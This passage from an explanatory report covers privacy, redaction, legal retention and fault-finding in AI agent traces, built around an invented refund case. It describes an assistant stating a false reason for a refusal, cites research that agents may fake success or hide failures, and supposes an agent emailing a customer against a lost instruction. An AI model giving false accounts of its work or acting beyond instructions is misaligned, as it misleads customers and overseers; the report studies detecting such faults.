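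OpenTelemetry says that storing text on spans works best when volumes are manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the trace storage complies with them, for example in testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately. The testing example assumes made-up data, but many teams test with copies of real conversations, which need the same protection as the originals.

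Separate storage can hold more text than the operator expects. Under the conventions, the code that uploads the text should run regardless of the content settings and of whether the sampler keeps the trace. An operator that has switched off content capture may therefore still be storing every prompt. The store may also contain text from requests whose spans the sampler dropped, and no trace links to that text. The shop should file each text under a customer, a conversation and a date, so that it can find and delete the text without using the trace.

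OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined how a span should refer to text stored elsewhere, so the shop has to invent an attribute for the reference, and another vendor's viewer won't be able to follow it. But the upload code can edit the text before the instrumentation writes it to the span, so the shop could keep the full text in a restricted store and a redacted version on the span.

### Different defaults in different products

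Like VS Code's Copilot and Microsoft's agent framework, NeMo Guardrails leaves out the text by default, according to NVIDIA's *Tracing Guardrails*. Other products record it by default, and Cloudflare's documentation covers one framework of each kind. Agents built with Think store no messages or tool data by default, while those built with Flue, from version 2, store messages, standing instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results. Both kinds of agent appear in the same dashboard, so a company that runs both could see no text from the Think agent and wrongly assume that the Flue agent stores none either.

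OpenAI's Agents SDK traces every run unless a developer turns tracing off. The traces include sensitive data unless a developer sets an environment variable to exclude it, according to the SDK's code on GitHub (2025). A team that installs the SDK and changes nothing will therefore record its customers' text. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a user reports finding no way to delete traces that contained sensitive data by mistake. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have added a way since, but a team should try deleting a test trace before it records real customers' text.

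A tracing package's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it stores prompts by default. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* (2026) documents a package for the same SDK. The package writes prompts and replies to spans by default, which OpenTelemetry advises against.

Defaults can also change. In June 2025, *Data Privacy*, from the error-monitoring company Sentry, described a default that collected only details such as model names and token counts. In the current version, the default includes prompts, replies and tool data. Before version 3.0 of its Python library, Sentry treated this text as personal data and left it out, so an operator that upgrades without reading the notes may start sending its customers' messages to Sentry. Setting the content option explicitly in every service is safer. The operator can then send a test message containing a made-up word and search for that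 word everywhere traces end up.

### How one card number ends up in 20 spans

Suppose a customer and an assistant exchange 20 turns of 500 tokens, counting both the message and the reply. The conversation is 10,000 tokens long. Because every call includes the earlier turns, recording its full input and output puts 500 tokens in the first span, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the last:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens

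The trace store then holds more than ten times as much text as the customer and the assistant wrote. If the customer typed her card number in the first turn, it is in all 20 spans. With three model calls per turn, as in the refund case, it would be in 60, and the guardrail spans might contain more copies.

Long histories are also more likely to be truncated. Cloudflare limits span size and may cut off long messages and tool results. It warns that its traces are not a complete record of a conversation. The last spans of a long conversation are the largest, so they are the most likely to lose text, and disputes are often about how a conversation ended.

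An operator can store each message once and give each span an ordered list of the messages the program sent. In the refund case, this would reduce the stored text from 6,680 tokens to 2,800, because the input of the third model call already contains everything the first two received or produced. The list has to match what the program actually sent, because some programs summarize or drop older turns to save tokens. If an investigator reassembled the original messages in such a case, they would believe the model had information it never received.

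### Redaction

Redaction replaces sensitive values with a marker such as "[REDACTED]". Databricks shows developers how to do this in MLflow with a filter that searches each span for text matching an email pattern before the span leaves the program. A second example removes bank account numbers from tool calls. It checks every message and tool field because the number may appear anywhere in the conversation. Pattern matching works well for values with a fixed format, but it misses a card number that the customer spells out in words or splits across two messages, and it is little use for names.

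Sentry redacts text only after it reaches Sentry's servers, so the operator has already sent the original to another company. In AI records, its default rules replace email addresses, credit card numbers, IBANs, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a kind of access key). Sentry keeps this list shorter than its list for other data so that conversations stay readable. The default rules leave names, home addresses, phone numbers and order numbers in the text.

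The share of sensitive items that a tool finds is called its recall. If N is the number of items per day and r is the recall, the tool misses N × (1 − r) of them. For the 13,400 messages a day estimated above, with one item each, the results for three assumed values of recall are:

| Recall (assumed) | Items missed per day | Items missed in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,340 | 80,400 |
| 95% | 670 | 40,200 |
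| 99% | 134 | 8,040 |

If the shop stores the full history with every call, each missed item also appears in many spans. The shop should measure recall on a hand-labelled sample of its own conversations, because a tool that does well on tidy forms may do worse on chat. Karnam and colleagues measured 79% accuracy for GPT-4o, a large general model, on real chats. Accuracy reflects false alarms as well as misses, so it can't be converted into recall, but the result suggests that the task is hard.

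Even perfect redaction of names and numbers may leave a person recognizable. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then had a model infer such traits from the remaining messages. The model's weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect labels, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The country score may be too high because place names may have remained in the text. According to the paper's introduction, the filtering also removed named entities, but the methods section describes the entity search only as a way to measure disclosure. Wrong guesses can also do harm, and the model labeled 165 of the 360 women as men.

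Redaction can also remove what an investigator needs. If the shop's redaction tool treats dates as personal data, it deletes the delivery date from the lookup result, and nobody can check whether the model had the information to work out that 12 days had passed. Replacing the date with "12 days before the request" would protect the customer nearly as well and keep the useful fact.

The shop also has to redact its policy engine's log. Open Policy Agent's masking rules apply only to the input, the result and the stored results of outside lookups. If the operator has chosen to log request headers, these rules can't remove an access key from them, so the shop should keep any header that contains a key out of the log.

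### Hashing with and without a key

An operator can replace a value with its hash instead of deleting it. The same value always gives the same hash, so the operator can still see that two traces belong to one customer. The hash can't be reversed, but if there are few possible values, anyone can hash each one and look for a match.

A nine-digit customer number has 10⁹ possible values. To find the number behind a hash, an attacker does the following:

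1. Calculate the hash of 000000000 and compare it with the stored one.
2. Do the same for 000000001, and continue up to 999999999.
3. Stop at the match, which is the customer's number.

At an assumed speed of 10 million hashes per second, the search takes 100 seconds. The attacker can also save the results and use them to look up every other customer immediately. Card numbers are longer but often no safer. If the attacker knows the six digits that identify the issuer and the last four, which shops often print on receipts, only six of the 16 digits are unknown. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so only 100,000 of the 1,000,000 possible combinations are valid, and trying them all takes a hundredth of a second.

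A keyed hash adds a secret key k to the calculation, so the hash of a value x is h = H(k, x). Someone who steals only the traces can't test guesses without k. The operator can still link traces as long as it keeps using the same key. It has to store the key away from the traces, because a thief who gets both can run the search above.

The tracing tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues can store an unkeyed SHA-256 hash and a short preview of each message, prompt and set of tool arguments. The hashes help to match messages between agents, but they don't keep short texts secret. If an attacker knows the order number and the format of the `issue_refund` arguments, there are only 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000.00 to try. The preview may reveal the start of the message without any guessing.

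An investigator can use the same weakness. Suppose the shop stored only a keyed hash of the notice that the model received after the block. Both possible wordings are in the shop's source code, so the shop can hash each one with the key and see which matches. This works only for text that someone can guess exactly, so the shop couldn't recover the model's reply. But if the customer sent in a copy of the reply, the shop could confirm that it matches the original exactly.

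### Encryption, access and retention

An operator that needs the full text for a while but must be able to delete it for one person can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key. Destroying a customer's key makes all copies of that text unreadable, including those in the 20 spans and in backups. This fails if the backups also contain the keys, or if an engineer has pasted the decrypted conversation into a bug report. Text about the customer in another customer's trace, such as a retrieved support ticket, also stays readable because the program encrypted it with the other customer's key.

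Encryption makes it harder to search conversations for a pattern. Once the shop knows about the false reply, it will want to find everyone else who received a similar one. To do that, it has to decrypt every conversation from that period and look for the words "30-day window". It can't search the conversations of customers whose keys it has destroyed.

Role-based access means that a person's job determines what they can open. The shop's engineers might see spans without text, while a complaints manager can open one conversation after entering a complaint number, and the system records each time she does. The full text remains available for a later investigation, but everyday debugging is slower, and teams under pressure tend to give everyone the manager's role. Role-based access also works only if the database checks who is making each request. DeepSeek's database accepted requests from anyone,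 so roles in a viewing tool would not have protected the chats. Encrypting the chats would have protected them, provided the keys were stored elsewhere.

A short retention period limits how much a single exposure can reveal. At a rate of 13,400 messages a day containing identifiers or credentials, a store that keeps text for seven days holds about 94,000 such messages. Keeping text for 60 days raises that to about 800,000, and keeping it for a year raises it to nearly 5 million. DeepSeek's oldest log entry was 23 days old when Wiz published its findings. If the company had kept its logs for only seven days, an intruder would have found about 30% as much, assuming a steady volume.

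Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. That is long enough to fix a bug on the day it appears, but too short to investigate many complaints. The customer in the refund case wrote on 27 August, so on the paid plan her trace would be gone by early September, quite possibly before she learned that the shop's returns page contradicted the reply.

The shop could reasonably keep conversation text out of the decision log and put the text of the traces it keeps in a separate store for 60 days, unless the law sets another period. The store would hold each message once, encrypted with the customer's own key. The program would remove card numbers and credentials before writing anything, since no complaint about a refund requires them. If the customer complained within those 60 days, the manager could read both the notice the model received and the reply it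 wrote. After that, the log would still show the €300 rule, but the shop would need the customer's copy of the chat to see the reason the assistant gave.

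## Meeting the laws on keeping, deleting and disclosing traces

The shop chose to keep conversation text for 60 days, but the law can lengthen or shorten that period. The EU's AI Act requires the operators of some systems to keep logs for at least six months. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids them from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A court can also order a company to keep text it was about to delete, as a New York court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

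### What high-risk systems have to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Most of these serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or access to public benefits. Others are safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Handling refunds falls into neither group, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log its decision on the €480. These duties would normally apply to a bank whose assistant assessed people's loan applications.

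Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own assistant is both, even if the assistant uses another company's model.

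Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

For all other high-risk systems, the article requires logs of relevant events and doesn't mention prompts, replies or recorded reasoning. The bank could log that a policy check ran, which rule applied and what the result was, without storing the conversation. But some risks are visible only in the text. If the assistant gave applicants false reasons for refusals, its event log would look normal, as the nine spans did in the refund case. To detect this, the bank would have to keep some of the text or run a check on each reply and log the result. Logging only the results would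 store much less personal data, but if the check was wrong about a reply, nobody could later examine that reply.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. This is an interpretation of the Act's aims, and Article 12 does not list these failures. But the argument is another reason to keep a copy of what an employee saw before approving a loan.

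### The six-month minimum and its start date

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow for exceptions in other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, and cover only the logs under the organisation's control. If a vendor hosts the assistant and holds its logs, the bank should secure access to them in the contract. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so the bank may have to keep them much longer than six months.

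These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. *ISO/IEC 24970* is an international standard on AI system logging, and *EN 18229-1* is a European one that refers to it. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was still out for comment. An operator should check ISO's catalogue before citing *ISO/IEC 24970* as published. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European standard is intended for harmonisation under the Act. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system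 built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC (2025) requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk and to justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover privacy constraints, retention policies and what the system does when its log storage is full. Organisations may limit a log's contents or retention to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. An operator that follows the draft therefore has to decide for itself whether to store prompts, and has to record its reasons.

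Naik and colleagues claim that their product turns traces into evidence packages that map to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), among others. Such a package could save an auditor time, but it can't show that the operator chose the right events to log.

### Prompts in traces under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the shop even though its assistant isn't high-risk, because its traces concern identifiable customers. Turning off content capture doesn't change this. The identifier `conv_7731` is personal data as long as the shop can link it to the customer's account. A keyed hash of her customer number is also personal data while the shop has the key.

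| GDPR rule | What it requires | Effect on the shop's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Collect data for stated purposes and don't reuse it for incompatible ones | The shop can't assume that it may train a model on text it keeps for complaints |
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Process only the data that the purpose requires | The refund check needs the price and delivery date, but not the phone number |
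| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Don't keep data in identifiable form for longer than necessary | Each type of record needs its own period and a reason for it |
| Access, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their data on request, normally within a month | The shop has to search its spans, its text store and its vendors' systems |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on request in certain cases, for example when the purpose has ended | The shop has to delete every copy or destroy the customer's encryption key |
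| Restriction, Article 18 | In certain cases, keep data but stop using it | A customer who needs a trace for a legal claim can ask the shop not to delete it |

The AI Act's minimum and the GDPR's limits conflict less than they appear to. An operator can keep events for six months and delete the text after 60 days, since the Act sets no period for prompts as such. The two laws are harder to reconcile when only the text would reveal the risk. The Act lets data protection law override the six months, but the GDPR sets no fixed period to replace them. The operator therefore has to work out how long it needs the text, and should be able to justify that period to a regulator.

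An organisation can't justify keeping traces for a long period by saying that customers might ask for their data. Under Recital 64 of the GDPR, it should not keep personal data only to answer possible requests. Handling complaints is a better reason, provided the retention period roughly matches the time in which complaints arrive.

Despite the right to erasure, an operator may keep data that it needs to comply with EU or national law, or for legal claims. If the customer in the refund case asked for erasure while disputing the refusal, the shop could keep what it needed for the dispute, but the dispute wouldn't justify keeping her unrelated conversations. An access request can be harder to answer, because the shop would have to remove other people's details, such as those in a retrieved support ticket, before sending her a copy.

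### What an affected person may be told

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

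The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

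Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties, so operators should check its start date separately.

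### Whether the refund trace would supply an explanation

No employee took part in blocking the €480, so the decision was fully automated. It is less certain that its effect was significant enough for Article 22 to apply. EU consumer law generally gives people who buy goods online 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the purchase. The customer wrote on day 12, so if she bought from an EU shop and no exception applied, the reply may have led her to miss the statutory deadline. That would make the effect more serious than an ordinary delay in paying €480. The shop could answer that the assistant's reply did not take away her right of withdrawal.

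If Article 22 did apply, the policy check's span and the decision log would contain almost everything the shop needed for its explanation. They record the amount, the rule and revision `r41`, so an employee could work out what would have changed the result. The shop could write: "Our system blocked your refund because it was for €480 and we only pay refunds of up to €300 automatically. The delivery date played no part, and your return is within the 30-day window." Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sending the customer all nine spans would be a poor substitute, because she would have to find the relevant comparison herself.

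The shop must take its explanation from the rule, not the assistant's reply, because the rule contains the principles applied to her data. An employee who answered her request by copying the sentence about the 30-day window would give her the false reason again. She is entitled to a copy of that sentence as part of her data, if the shop still has it. Article 15(1)(h) probably doesn't also require the shop to explain why the model wrote the sentence, since the sentence didn't determine the refusal.

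Article 86 would raise a different problem if refunds were in Annex III. The model's output was to pay the refund, but a handwritten rule blocked the payment. The shop could argue that it hadn't based the refusal on an AI system's output, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover rules written entirely by people. The customer could reply that the assistant, including its checks, is one system. This argument wouldn't arise under the GDPR, because Article 22 covers any automated processing, however simple. The trace would help both sides by showing the model's output and the rule's result separately.

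If a classifier had blocked the refund, the shop would have to test how different data would have changed the result.

### The ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The news organisations suing the company also wanted to know what ChatGPT had written for its users. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would take either step without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered it to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

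According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, along with the inputs and outputs of API calls (calls from customers' own programs). The order suspended this for ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for API customers without a zero-retention agreement. Customers with such an agreement weren't affected because OpenAI never stored their text. A shop whose assistant used the API without this agreement that summer could have deleted its own traces on schedule while OpenAI kept a copy of its customers' messages.

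District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already separated, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also go on keeping logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the requests come from.

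The dispute over 20 million conversations concerned other data. The news organisations had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this because the other conversations could also show whether ChatGPT competes with the original works, which matters for OpenAI's fair use defence (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's restrictions on access protected those interests well enough. OpenAI says it has complied (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*).

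According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sampled conversations took place between December 2022 and November 2024. They predate the preservation order, so OpenAI still held them under its normal practice. The sample didn't include API or enterprise customers.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). As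 of 2 November, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A court can override an operator's deletion schedule, so the operator should tell customers that legal duties may delay deletion. It also needs a way to stop deletion for particular accounts or dates without keeping everything. This legal hold must also stop the destruction of encryption keys. In US federal cases, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before any court order, once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit.

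An operator with European customers may face a US order to keep records that the GDPR requires it to delete. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations refers to EU and member state law, so a US order does not meet it on its own. The exception for legal claims may help, but the operator would have to show that it needs those particular records. This conflict can't arise over text that the operator never stored.

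### A retention table for the shop

The table applies these rules to the refund request of 27 August 2026. The invented shop chose the periods in the fourth column. It keeps decisions for three years because the example assumes that customers have three years to bring a claim. If almost all disputes arrived within one year, three years would be hard to justify under the GDPR. Other national laws and contracts may add minimum periods.

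| Data | AI Act or GDPR minimum for this shop | Minimum if the system were high-risk | The shop's choice | Result in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log, without conversation text | None | Six months for relevant events | Three years | Delete on 27 August 2029 |
| Spans without text, for every denial and a sample of the rest | None | Six months for relevant events, which the operator must not sample away | Six months | Delete on 27 February 2027 |
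| Prompts, replies and tool results in those traces | None | No separate period for text; six months if the text is part of the required log | 60 days | Delete on 26 October 2026 |
| Card numbers and credentials in messages | None | None for a system of this kind | Remove before storage | Nothing to delete |
| Policy rules and prompt templates | None | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into use, if they are part of the provider's technical documentation | Three years after last use | Keep revision `r41` at least until 27 August 2029 |
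| Payment records | None; national tax and accounting law sets the period | The same | The statutory period | No payment, so no record |
| Any of these records under a complaint, restriction request or court order | As long as the restriction or order requires | The same, and never less than the minimum above | Suspend deletion for the matching records only | If she complains by 26 October 2026, keep her trace and its text until the dispute ends |

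## Working out from a trace what happened

Suppose the customer complains on 5 October 2026, while the shop still has the text of her conversation. The manager can work through the trace as follows:

1. Fix the outcome in question.
2. Check that the record is complete.
3. Put the steps in order.
4. List what each step received and returned.
5. Compare the facts stated in the reply with the tool results.
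6. Find the first step that departs from what the shop required.

The complaint covers two outcomes. The shop didn't pay the €480, and the assistant told the customer that the 30-day window had passed. Different steps produced these outcomes, so a manager who treats them as one will probably look for a single fault that doesn't exist.

To check completeness, she looks for the denial in the policy engine's log and for any refund in the payment service's records. She also counts the input tokens in the stored text of the third model call, which should total about 2,720. If something is missing, she can continue, but she should mark every conclusion that depends on it.

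Start times usually show the sequence of events, but they come from different machines, whose clocks may disagree. If the order service's clock ran 200 milliseconds slow, the lookup would appear to start at 760 milliseconds, while the model was still writing the call that requested it. A tool can't answer a call before the program sends it, so the manager should rely on that dependency rather than the clock.

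The fourth step gives her the following table, in which all the values are invented.

| Span | Received | Returned | As the shop required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Input guardrail | The customer's message | Allow | Yes |
| 3 First model call | The message and the shop's instructions | A proposed lookup | Yes |
| 4 `lookup_order` | The order number | €480, delivered 12 days ago | Yes, if the carrier's record agrees |
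| 5 Retrieval | A search query | Three documents, one on the 30-day window | Yes |
| 6 Second model call | The conversation so far, with the lookup result and documents | A proposed refund of €480 | Yes, unless its instructions mentioned the €300 limit |
| 7 Policy check | €480 and 12 days | Deny, under `auto_refund_limit` | Yes |
| 8 Third model call | The same material, the proposal and the notice of the block | A reply that the window has passed | No |
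| 9 Output guardrail | The reply | Allow | Yes, because it checks only for offensive language |

The reply makes three claims that she can check. The first, that the return window is 30 days, matches the retrieved document. The second, that the window has passed, contradicts the lookup, which returned 12 days. The third, which is only implied, is that the shop refused the refund for this reason, but the denial came from the €300 limit. If the underlying records are accurate, the trace therefore proves that the limit rule blocked the refund and that the stated reason was false. If the order service had the wrong delivery date, the window might have passed, but the reply would still contradict the data that the model received.

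Claims about actions need the same check. Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure may fake success or hide evidence of failure. If the reply had included a promise that the money was on its way, the manager would need a payment record before believing it.

For the last step, she needs a standard from outside the trace, such as the rules and instructions in force on 27 August. The table suggests that the third model call was at fault, but it has no row for the notice of the block, because the shop's program wrote the notice between spans 7 and 8 without creating a span. She can find the notice only in the third call's input. If the notice included the €300 limit, the third model call is the first step at fault. If it contained only an instruction to inform the customer politely, and the shop requires its programs to pass on the true reason, the notice is the first fault.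 The model's false sentence is then the second, since the vague notice didn't require the model to make up a reason.

### Parent links and causes

A parent link shows which operation called another, but not what caused the content of the result. In the refund trace, the program put the retrieved document on returns into the input for the reply, but no link connects the document to the reply. The links also depend on how developers arranged the spans. If the shop moved its policy check under an `execute_tool` span, as Microsoft's layout allows, the tree would change without any change to the conversation.

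The mistake is easier to make when several agents work together. Suppose a planning agent calls a coding agent, which deletes the wrong file because it took the file name from a document it retrieved itself. A reader may blame the plan, because the coding agent's span sits under the planner's. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it can lead people to blame one agent for what another did.

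It is more useful to take a phrase from the output and find where it first appears in the earlier steps. If "30-day window" first appears in the retrieved document, the model could have taken it from there. But it could also have written the phrase without the document, since many shops have a 30-day window. The search narrows down the possible sources, and a test with a changed input can then show which mattered.

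### Faults that surface many steps later

The first wrong step may come long before anyone notices a problem, or even in another trace. In a variation on the refund case, the assistant keeps notes on customers between conversations. In July, it correctly noted that this customer's latest order had arrived on 20 July. She then placed the €480 order, which arrived on 15 August. On 27 August, the program loads the old note into the model's input, and the model counts 38 days since delivery instead of 12.

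The note was true when the assistant wrote it, so the July trace contains no error. The fault occurred later, when the program loaded the note as if it were current. To establish this, the manager needs to know when the assistant wrote the note and during which request, so the program should store a date and a trace-id with every note.

Lost instructions are harder to spot because the instruction is simply missing from the trace and no step looks wrong. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent System Operations* that many agent programs keep only the most recent part of a long conversation and may discard early but important instructions. An agent told at step 2 never to contact customers directly might lose that instruction at step 30 and email a customer at step 45. An investigator who reads only the steps around the email won't find the cause. She has to compare the inputs of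 successive model calls to find the first one that lacks the instruction. Wang, Pei and colleagues also describe planning errors, such as a missing subtask, which can affect later work before the agents assigned to it have started.

Researchers can study such effects by deliberately introducing a fault and measuring what follows. Seyedghorban and colleagues added a one-second delay to either the first model call in the planning phase or a message from the planning agent to the coding agent. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times with each delay and five times without one. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a result of 1 means a one-second delay lengthened the run by one second.

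In a small demonstration with two agents, delaying a model call by one second was followed by an average of 1.05 seconds of extra work, and delaying a message by one second was followed by 1.30. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents design, write and test software together, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2 seconds. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a minority of very slow runs must have pulled the averages up. ChatDev's agents also take a different path each time, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Because a delay doesn't change what a message says, these figures don't measure how far a wrong fact would spread. Researchers could use the same tool to test this, since it can also shorten messages or return malformed answers.

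### Who&When and TRAIL

The refund trace has nine spans, and a person can read it in a few minutes. Other traces have hundreds, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes Who&When, a dataset built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks were realistic questions that required the agents to search the web or work with files.

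Three experts read each log and marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. They needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. Before they discussed the difficult cases, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives each method's average over both kinds of system, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task.

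| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% come from different methods, though the paper's abstract gives both as results of the best method. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step. Naming the agent is easier partly because one agent may act many times in a run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

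The methods did much worse on long logs. The Magentic-One logs had between 5 and 130 steps, and on the longest group every method found the exact step close to 0% of the time. Near misses were more common. When the model read the whole log, it came within five steps of the fault in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, which could save a person some reading. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An operator with hundreds of complaints could use such a model to decide which component to repair first, even though it couldn't rely on the model's diagnosis of any one complaint.

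*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set the broader task of finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Its 148 OpenTelemetry traces came from a research assistant and a coding agent and contained 1,987 spans. Four annotators with experience in software engineering found 841 errors in 575 of the spans, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for locating errors in the research traces and 23.8% in the coding traces. When it also had to name the type of error, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the models. Almost every model scored zero on errors in which an agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions. People also struggle to find these errors, because the cause and effect can be far apart.

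### Results from 2026

Newer models and methods do better, though they still often pick the wrong step. *DeFA* (2026) reports a rerun of the step-by-step method on Who&When with three models, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the logs and came within three steps in about 60%. Part of the improvement on the earlier 14.2% comes from a change in averaging. *DeFA* pools all 184 logs, most of which are short, while the earlier average gave the long Magentic-One logs half the weight. With pooled weights, GPT-4o's result would have been about 16%.

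*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports some of the year's highest accuracy figures, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. Its method removes steps that are unlikely to matter, then gives the rest to an existing diagnosis method, along with a record of which step invoked which. This preparation raised the existing method's step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. At 50.0%, an operator that acted on every answer would still repair the wrong step half the time. The figure is comparable with other results only if the logs, the model and the access to correct answers were the same.

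All these scores depend on the labels. In Who&When, an answer counts as correct if it matches the experts' judgement, and the experts could have been wrong. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which avoids this problem by taking successful runs, planting one error in each and keeping only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

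*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.91 on the critical step in customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 in coding runs of about 120 steps. This suggests that a second reader would probably confirm the manager's finding on a nine-step trace, but people may reasonably disagree about a long coding run.

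Investigators also can't save time by reading only one end of a trace. The decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), while those in *TRAJDEBUG*'s dataset often come in the middle or towards the end.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

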